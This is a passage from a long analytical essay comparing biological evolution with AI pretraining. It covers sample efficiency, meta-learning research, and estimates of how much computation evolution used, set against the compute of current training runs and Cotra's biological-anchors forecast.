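Another part is the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues could not get this to work reliably in models of BabyLM size. They cite earlier research in which the circuits it needs formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times as much text as a young child hears. This is some of the better evidence for the pretraining view, because a child seems to start out as a quick learner, while a model becomes one only after reading far more text than a child hears.

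It would be useful to separate the effect of becoming a better learner from the effect of knowing more. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes an entry to the 2026 challenge that trains first on structural data and then on human language. If such a first stage contains no facts about the world and still speeds up the second, it resembles evolution more closely than ordinary pretraining does.

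### Sight and action

Counting words leaves out most of what a child experiences. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has popularized a rough estimate of how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, come to 6 × 10^13 bytes, so on this measure the child has received more data than the model.

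But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one moment to the next, so it adds little new information. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be the main reason that children need fewer words.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the BabyLM entries that used pictures beat the organizers' own models. This doesn't settle the matter, because captioned photographs are very different from a child's view of a kitchen, and the organizers acknowledge that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held the entrants back.

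Action may matter more. Infants wave their arms, drop things and see what happens, so they can seek experience that teaches them what they don't yet know, whereas a model in pretraining has to take whatever text comes next. Adults also help children by pointing and by talking about things they can both see. BabyLM tried a version of this by letting small models practise with a larger model as their teacher, but none of these entries beat the best text-only models. That result probably wouldn't trouble Sutton, since a teacher trained only on text cannot show a pupil how the physical world responds.

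### A genome and a set of weights

Patel pointed out to Karpathy a difference between pretraining and evolution that complicates the analogy. A trained model's weights amount to a finished brain, but the genome is much too small to specify every connection in a brain, so the brain has to grow. Evolution therefore seems to have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge during a lifetime, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

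Karpathy conceded much of this but thought that some "miraculous compression" must be happening, because the zebra does run. Experiments with artificial networks suggest that such compression is possible. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the weights of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and before any training, the restored networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems, compression also helped the networks learn new tasks. A small genome can apparently hold a good deal of skill, and its size may even be an advantage, because it leaves room for little besides general patterns. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A language model has no such limit, or a much looser one, and can memorize many details.

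According to Karpathy, a network learns facts during pretraining and also develops circuits for noticing patterns and solving problems. Only the circuits resemble what evolution gave us. He suspects that the facts are a hindrance, because models rely on them and cope badly with problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody knows how much problem-solving ability would be left. A person who had forgotten every fact would be bad at solving problems, and the same may be true of a model.

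Patel and Karpathy also discussed when evolution would produce an animal that learns. If an animal always needs the same skill, evolution can build it in, as with the zebra's running. A skill that matters little isn't worth learning. Learning is useful when something important changes too quickly for evolution to build in a response. Pretraining puts a somewhat similar pressure on a model. No network can memorize how every document continues, so it predicts better if it can pick up the pattern of the current one.

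### How to spread the outer cost

Much of the argument about sample efficiency comes from counting different things. People who say that a child learns from 50 million words are leaving out evolution. People who say that a model needs 15 trillion tokens are including its pretraining, and often then ignoring how little it needs for the next task. A simple formula includes both:

cost per task = outer cost / number of tasks + inner cost

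The outer loop uses resources to make the learner, and the inner loop uses resources to learn one new task. We can measure both in examples, money or FLOP. Suppose training a network from scratch takes 10^19 FLOP per task, and an outer loop that uses 10^24 FLOP produces a learner that needs only 10^15 FLOP per task. The learner then reduces the compute needed for each task by a factor of 10,000.

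| Number of tasks | Outer cost per task | Total cost per task | Cost from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10^21 | about 10^21 | 10^19 |
| 100,000 | 10^19 | about 10^19 | 10^19 |
| 1 million | 10^18 | about 10^18 | 10^19 |
| 1 billion | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 10^19 |

The outer loop saves computation only after 10^24 / (10^19 − 10^15) tasks, or about 100,000. For a thousand tasks, using it would take about a hundred times as much computation as doing without it. At a billion tasks, the outer loop's computation per task equals the inner loop's.

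The break-even point hardly depends on how much compute the learner needs per task. If each task took 10^18 FLOP instead of 10^15, the outer loop would still break even after about 111,000 tasks. The share of tasks the learner helps with matters much more. If it is quick on only one task in ten and useless on the others, which then have to be done from scratch, breaking even takes about a million tasks. The learner's speed becomes important later, when the outer loop's compute has been spread over so many tasks that the inner loop accounts for most of the compute per task.

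A language model's pretraining data can be divided over many tasks, because the same weights serve everyone. Over a billion tasks, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to 15,000 tokens per task, or about 11,000 words. Evolution's search can likewise be divided among everyone who inherited the result. But the division is fair only if the learner helps with all of those tasks, including ones unlike those in its training.

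### Outer training that produced fast learners

Researchers have been building learners of this kind on purpose for about a decade. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used ordinary reinforcement learning as the outer loop for a recurrent network of the kind Clune discusses, which learns while its weights stay fixed. The network was trained on many small problems. It received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its internal activity from one attempt at a problem to the next.

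One set of problems used slot machines with up to 50 arms, each paying out at a different rate that the network had to discover. On most of them, the trained network did about as well as the best methods mathematicians had devised, but it fell behind on the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The researchers, who included Sutskever, then trained the same kind of network to imitate a mathematician's method, and it matched that method's performance. This showed that the network was capable of the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it by trial and error. The result is a small example of Karpathy's case for imitation.

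In simple mazes, the network usually reached its target sooner on the second attempt, though it sometimes failed to retain the target's location. A DeepMind team led by Jane Wang published much the same idea in the same month. The team's networks learned to exploit regularities in their training problems, such as bandit arms with related payouts. This helped them solve similar problems quickly, but relying on a regularity can cause mistakes on problems that lack it.

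In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent team (2023) trained an agent on a far larger scale, in a simulated three-dimensional world that could generate more than 10^40 different tasks. In a typical task, the agent had to find out which objects combine to make others, then produce the object that earned the reward. It had several tries at each task and a memory that lasted from one try to the next. On new, hand-designed tasks, it improved over a few minutes of play about as fast as human players did, without any change to its weights.

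The test tasks were new, but they took place in the same world, with the same physics and familiar kinds of rules. The result shows that training on a wide range of tasks can produce an agent that quickly learns new tasks within that range. It provides very little evidence about whether the agent could learn to drive or read.

In-context learning in language models works on a much wider range of tasks, and nobody had to design them. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on adding pairs of three-digit numbers. It got about 34% right without examples and about 80% right with worked examples in the prompt. Karpathy thinks the network may run something like a small gradient descent internally as it processes the examples. He recalls research in which networks given pairs of numbers lying on a line learned to continue the line, and their internal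 workings resembled gradient descent.

Patel compared how much a model stores per token from its training text and from a prompt. The largest Llama 3 model at the time of release had 70 billion weights, or about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text. When the same model reads a prompt, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. The comparison fits Karpathy's description of what a model remembers from training as a "hazy recollection", while the contents of the prompt are directly available to it. However, storage isn't the same as learning, and most of the working memory may be redundant.

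GPT-3 had surely read about addition before, so the examples may mostly have shown it which familiar task to do. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a less familiar task, translating to and from Kalamang. This language of western New Guinea has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers gave the models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. They scored each translation by how much its strings of letters overlapped with those of a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who had learned from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model did about as well as that person.

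Here the model and the person learned a similar amount from the same material, so a model's sample efficiency after pretraining can be close to a person's. Both had a large head start, since they could already read English and use a grammar book. Pretraining evidently helps a model learn a new language, but it may help less with skills that nobody has written a book about.

Newer work trains language models to explore. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for each attempt separately, so the agent has no reason to use one attempt to gather information for the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang et al., 2025) instead rewarded agents over a series of attempts and had them write down what they learned after each one. This raised performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on a box-pushing puzzle, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated online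 shop. The agents also did better on harder puzzles and on some kinds of task they had not seen in training. The gains are modest, but the agents started from a pretrained model that could already read, plan and take notes, none of which the networks of 2016 could do.

### Human text as an inheritance

Pretraining also has a resource that evolution lacked, in the knowledge that people have worked out and written down over thousands of years.

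In the interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation of human success. Hunting seals in the Arctic requires a long series of steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work this out alone. The knowledge built up as each generation copied its elders and made small changes. Sutton accepted the account but considered culture "a small thing" on top of the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

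If Sutton is right about squirrels, pretraining copies only the easy part of intelligence. Yet culture makes an enormous difference to what people can do. Patel cited an argument by Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, that people had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. On this account, they needed the time in between to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge. Models benefit from that culture from the start of training. Karpathy agreed only in part. In October 2025, he thought that models had inherited human culture but had none of their own, and he asked why a model couldn't write a book for other models.

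Estimates of the outer-loop resources behind a language model normally include the computation used to train it, but not the work of producing the text it learns from. A company deciding whether to train a model can reasonably ignore that work, because people have already written the text. But an estimate of what an unaided search would need has to include it, along with the evolution of the people who wrote the text.

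## How much computation evolution used

Most estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution on a computer, with no human text to learn from, start from nervous systems. They multiply the number of neurons alive at one time by the computation needed to imitate each one and by how long animals have had neurons. Published estimates range from about 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP, mainly because people disagree about what else to count.

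### Counting insect brains

Shulman and Bostrom begin their count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because a programmer doesn't have to reinvent the cell. They count neurons instead of organisms because an evolutionary algorithm usually spends most of its computation on scoring candidates, and scoring a brain requires simulating it as it develops, learns and acts. They therefore leave out the 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple microbes alive today, which have no brains to simulate.

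Insects dominate what is left. About 10^19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To get a high estimate, Shulman and Bostrom give every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

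Shulman and Bostrom then imagine squeezing a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, so the computer has to work a billion times faster than life did:

speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

The last term depends on how closely the simulation follows real neurons. Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the total computation, which doesn't depend on how long the run takes.

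| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many separate sections | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

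Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Their inputs support the upper end but not the lower one. The least computationally demanding models they describe need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which puts the lower end at 10^34 FLOP/s. A simulation running at 10^31 FLOP/s could perform only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

The corrected figure, 10^34 FLOP/s, also fits better with Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, which is just about enough for the printed lower end but not for the corrected figure.

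### Counting worms

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy reached its figure by a shorter route, which Nuño Sempere quotes in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra took nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, to be typical of the animals that have lived since neurons appeared. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s:

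10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, a span Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. The total is therefore 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would have roughly doubled that total if they had existed throughout this period, but human populations were tiny for almost all of it.

This result is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but partly by coincidence, since the two estimates count different animals. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. If other nematodes are similar, all nematodes together have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, fewer than the 10^24 that Shulman and Bostrom estimate for insects. Astral Codex Ten accepts Cotra's treatment of all animals except nematodes as negligible. This is reasonable if most insects have only a few thousand neurons, but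 not if they have as many as a fruit fly.

Cotra's rates per neuron also differ, at about 30 FLOP/s for a nematode and about 10,000 for a human. This may be reasonable, since human neurons have many more connections. With Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons, the nematode rate gives a total of about 3 × 10^42 FLOP and the human rate gives 10^45. So even if we count only neurons, 10^41 could easily be too low by a factor of ten, and possibly by much more.

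### The world outside the brain

Sempere's own objection is that Cotra's count leaves out the environment. A rerun of evolution would need a simulated world for its animals, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Sempere did not know how detailed the world would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere.

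Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt calculated totals for these examples during a 2023 mentorship programme. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, they put a billion years on Minecraft's hardware at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a billion years on a computer used for simulating the atmosphere at 4 × 10^29. Both are far less than a billionth of 10^41, so adding them barely changes the total. But a single copy of Minecraft serves only a handful of players, far fewer than the 10^21 worms that evolution had.

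A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Sempere's post calculated more carefully how detailed a simulated world could be without noticeably raising the total computation. If the brains use 10^25 FLOP/s, the world can use 4 × 10^24. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, that gives each square metre nearly 10^10 FLOP/s, and each ten-metre square about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Sempere wasn't sure the world would divide so neatly, because animals and objects cross from one square to the next.

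Dividing the budget by animals instead of by area gives a much worse result, with only about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. Raising this to 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, the speed of a modest graphics card, would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered enough to justify this. But worms account for nearly all the computation in Cotra's estimate, so anyone who leaves them out of the simulated world should probably leave them out of the count of brain computation too.

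Cotra had considered the problem and thought that the learner would still use most of the computation. In existing video-game research, the program that plays the game and the engine that runs it use roughly similar amounts of computation. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the world has to be lifelike, since an artificial setting built to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Both replies are plausible. But while an artificial world that takes little computation to run may be enough to produce intelligence, nobody has seen evolution succeed in one, so an estimate based on one would no longer be an upper bound drawn from what evolution did.

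Other critics think the division between brain and world is itself a mistake. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger known as Meandering Moose argues that neurons have no special place in natural selection. During a lifetime, the brain is the thing that improves. Across generations, DNA is what improves, and a worm's gut or immune system affects which DNA survives just as its neurons do. On this view, a true upper bound needs a simulation of every molecule. Meandering Moose allows one operation per atom per second and multiplies:

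10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the surroundings × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The blog post gives the answer as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably a typo. Even 10^60 is much too low for a real molecular simulation. Such simulations usually use time steps of about a femtosecond, so each atom would need at least 10^15 updates per second instead of one. Nobody has given a good reason to think that intelligence depends on the position of every atom in a worm. The calculation mainly shows that an estimate has no natural upper limit once it includes the whole physical world.

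### A limit from physics

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil estimated how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported, rather than counting what organisms computed. He arrived at about 10^45 FLOP.

His reasoning uses Landauer's principle, which links information to heat. A memory cell that holds one bit may contain either 0 or 1. Erasing it forces it into a single known state, whatever it held before, so the cell has fewer possible states than it had. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow disorder to vanish from the world as a whole, and the lost disorder has to leave the cell as heat. The smallest amount of energy this can take is:

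E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth takes in and gives off about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for at most about 10^47 erasures a year.

As Ahuja and Schmidt set out the next step, Erdil lowers this ceiling for four reasons:

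| Reason | Reduction in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| One arithmetic operation needs 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Real physical systems work far above Landauer's limit | 4–5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy has nothing to do with evolution | 2–3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil uses about 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total would be 10^46 with the smallest reduction and 10^43 with the largest.

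This method is appealing because it relies on the Earth's energy budget, which physicists know well, instead of the number of nematodes in the world, which nobody has counted. Its ceiling also covers any information processing in guts, immune systems and single cells, which an estimate based on neurons misses. But the ceiling applies only to what nature could have computed, and Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer may need an enormous number of operations to predict how water flows downhill. Rerunning evolution on a realistic simulated planet could therefore take far more than 10^45 FLOP.

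Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to tighten the bound. They assumed that the average joule of sunlight supports less computation than a joule used by a human, so they converted the Earth's energy into operations at the human rate. They report an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP if the rate is based on everything a person eats, and 6 × 10^40 if it is based on the brain's energy use alone. They suggest replacing Cotra's 10^41 with the first figure.

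These numbers don't follow from their stated method. A person runs on about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 10^-13 joules per operation. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, which at this rate is enough for 4 × 10^46 operations. Even the lowest brain estimate they cite, 10^12 FLOP/s, gives 4 × 10^43. Reaching their result therefore requires a further reduction of a thousandfold to a millionfold. Some reduction is reasonable, because most sunlight never passes through a living thing, but they do not explain one this large, so the revised figure is a weak reason to move away from 10^41.

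### An allowance for luck

All these totals are for one planet where evolution succeeded, so they are too low if that success took unusual luck. Erdil saw no obvious limit to how much they would need to be raised, since an infinite universe could contain arbitrarily many planets where evolution failed.

The AI researcher John Schulman replied that failed planets shouldn't count in full, because many separate short searches are usually worth much less than one long search that can build on its own progress. A programmer would therefore do better to extend one simulated history than to start a million new ones. Erdil then calculated how much longer that history would have to be. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the nth power of the time available, as in Carter's model. Erdil took Robin Hanson's work on the spacing of civilizations to suggest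 that a planet has roughly a one in 10^20 chance of producing an advanced civilization within ten billion years. On that estimate, the history would have to last 10^(20/n) times as long for success to be likely.

| Number of hard steps | Factor by which the search must grow |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 |
| 6 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | about 5 million |
| 2 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 10^20 |

Having many hard steps makes the correction smaller because extra time helps with every step at once.

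Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's correction for hard steps as at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's estimate to as much as 10^47 FLOP. That is roughly right for three or more hard steps, but Watson's revised history of the Earth, which has two or three, would require a correction of seven to ten orders of magnitude. However, a hard step adds to the estimate only if engineers have to repeat it, which excludes photosynthesis and complex cells. Erdil also notes that if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last few million years, they came too quickly to include a typical hard step, and no correction would be necessary. The correction could therefore range from zero to more than six orders of magnitude, depending on which steps were hard.

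### What a designed search could skip

The corrections so far mostly raise the estimate. The strongest reason to expect a lower figure is that natural selection was not directed toward producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste that a programmer could avoid.

Much of selection acted on traits other than intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for instance, must constantly evolve just to keep up with each other. Metabolism also took a great deal of selection, but most of it happened before there were neurons. An estimate that starts with nervous systems already excludes that earlier selection and should not subtract it again.

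Selection also often worked against intelligence. A larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and the ability to learn is of little use to an animal that will probably soon be eaten. When intelligence brings only a small advantage, genes for it spread slowly, and later improvements that depend on those genes are delayed. An experimenter could score intelligence directly and make the tests gradually harder.

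Mutation is wasteful too. The same lethal mutations occur again and again because nothing in the process records that they have already failed. Natural selection also doesn't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A search program could keep a list of failures and avoid anything resembling them.

In passages that readers quoted in the discussion of Sempere's post, Cotra added that there were probably far more wild animals than an efficient search would need, because the size of a population depends on how much food and space there is. She also pointed out that survival is a noisy measure of a design's quality, since lightning can kill a well-designed animal. A clean test would identify the better designs in fewer trials.

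Shulman and Bostrom say that nobody knows whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^41, a saving of 5 leaves 10^36 FLOP, which is still far too much to be feasible. A saving of 10 leaves 10^31, about 20,000 times the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. A saving of 25 leaves 10^16, which one modern AI chip can do in about ten seconds. That last combination of starting figure and saving is clearly too generous, because no one has evolved a human-level mind with so little computation, but ruling it out narrows the range very little.

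Nobody can narrow the estimate, partly because we have only one completed run of evolution. Without other runs in which someone removed parasites or tested animals for intelligence, we cannot measure how much each kind of waste contributed. The savings from removing different kinds of waste also overlap. For example, a program that scores candidates with less noise may need a smaller population, so multiplying the two savings would count part of the gain twice. Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful, since an arms race with parasites keeps a population genetically varied, and that variety may have helped evolution find better brains.

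The space of possible designs is also unknown. Ahuja and Schmidt discuss a review by Jennifer Lin, who proposed estimating how many brain architectures were available to evolution and how long various search methods would take to find a good one. Brains have more complex wiring than artificial networks and can change their structure during life, so she expected this space to be much larger than the one AI researchers explore. But she did not know how to specify it, and without a specification nobody can say how much computation a better search method would save.

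### The gap from today's training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably passed it, at nearly 10^27 FLOP according to New York Times figures cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest undisclosed runs of 2026 and projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. The table compares the main estimates of evolution's computation with Grok 4.

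| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's revision | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower end | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Erdil's thermodynamic bound | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Cotra's anchor with the full allowance for luck | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |
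| Molecular simulation | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 |

By Cotra's estimate, the worms would together perform as much computation in 50 seconds as was used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in a little over 20 years. Building more data centres can't sustain that growth for so long, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take 36 years.

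Energy is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, one of the largest in the world, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the data centre would need about 4.5 trillion years to perform 10^41 operations. In that time, it would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in nearly 40,000 years.

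Better chips would help, but Landauer's principle limits them too. At 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation, a perfect conventional computer at room temperature would still need 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules, which is 50 to 500 years of humanity's current energy use. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory escape this limit, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. A literal rerun of evolution is therefore impractical, and anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence is relying on savings in computation of unknown size.

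Models trained with 10^27 FLOP or less already do much intellectual work. Epoch AI reports that researchers acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks in September. So advanced reasoning does not require nearly as much computation as evolution used when engineers choose the design, gradients guide the training and people supply the text.

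Because these models had that help, they don't show how much computation an unaided search would need. They could exist whether evolution's true figure was 10^36 or 10^50. They also don't yet match people at everything. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from the institute's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Closing that gap might take a little computation or a lot, and evolution's total suggests only that it should take less than 10^41.

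One commenter on Erdil's post went further, arguing that deep learning had already discredited any forecast based on evolution's computation, because no such forecast would have predicted its success. Erdil answered, much as Karnofsky had, that the figure was only an upper bound. He also thought a decade of progress was not strong evidence against general AI requiring about 10^40 FLOP. His first reply is still sound, but the second is much harder to defend now that models trained with a ten-trillionth of that computation contribute to mathematical research.

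### What became of the forecast

Cotra's report tried to predict when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor was one of its six guesses about how much computation that training would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that all six guesses rest on the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can train a general intelligence, but differ in what counts as the brain's training. The lowest, based on one human lifetime, had a median of 10^27 FLOP, about what GPT-6 Astra used. Most of the others were between 10^32 and 10^37.

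Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Taken alone, it implied an even chance of transformative AI by about 2090, while the other five all reached that point by 2060. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought even 10% was too much, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient, and proposed 3%. Such changes would not have mattered much. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and a forecast that used only the anchor based on the human brain would have given nearly the same date. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's number and not Cotra's.)

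The main error was in another part of the model, Cotra's estimate of how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed for a given result. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards general AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow, well-defined task, so she assumed a slower rate.

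Cotra adjusted her estimate of algorithmic progress in the wrong direction. Later research found that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains. Matching AlexNet had become one of the easy tasks. John Crox compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency increased by about 200% a year, or threefold.

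Computation itself also grew somewhat faster than expected. Together with better algorithms, this multiplied "effective" computation, which counts both more chips and better use of them, by 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 Cotra had expected. Over five years, that is about a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Roughly three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Crox put the new numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a prediction of general AI in about 2030.

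This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters can plot computing power but not knowledge. Cotra underestimated progress in knowing how to use computation, although that knowledge improved fairly steadily and did not need the sudden change of method that Yudkowsky expected. A threefold gain each year also gives some idea of what informed variation can do. At that rate, researchers reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 60,000 in a decade. Nothing in the fossil record suggests that natural selection ever became more efficient so quickly.

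## How much a search learns from each trial

Natural selection uses so much computation partly because it learns so little from each trial. An animal may live for years and learn from thousands of its own mistakes, but selection responds only to how many offspring the animal leaves. Biologists and physicists have tried to calculate how quickly a species can build up useful genetic information this way, and the highest estimate is thousands of times the lowest.

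### Bits per generation

Suppose half the members of a species carry one version of a gene and half carry another. If the better version takes over completely, the species has gained one bit. For this to happen, carriers of the worse version must leave fewer descendants, so a species pays for each bit in lost offspring. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, showed that a species gains information in proportion to this loss of fitness, L:

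H = L / ln 2 bits per generation

Kimura put L at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, higher animals would have gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit that he first derived in 1995 by counting offspring. If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of the N survive to breed. Choosing them can supply at most about

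log2(N/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair the limit is one bit, and with sixteen it is three. All of an animal's traits share this limit, so a bit that improves the immune system is not available for the brain.

The usual rate is much lower than the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and its descendants take about 130 generations to become half the population. The ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, even if the right variants are always available at each stage.

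Worden applies the limit to brains. Animals with brains have gone through about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to improving the brain, the design of any brain contains at most about 10 million bits. The rapid growth of the human brain took only the last two million years. Worden counts 10,000 generations in that time, which implies 200 years per generation. With 25-year generations, there were 80,000, enough for about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, at the same rate.

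Worden concludes that human brains are mostly larger versions of other primates' brains, with very little new design. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach human-level AI by enlarging a simpler system. But a short description can still be hard to find. There are 2^8,000 possible strings of 8,000 bits, and we can't infer from the limit how many of them would have worked.

### What sex adds

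David MacKay, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains roughly one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with it.

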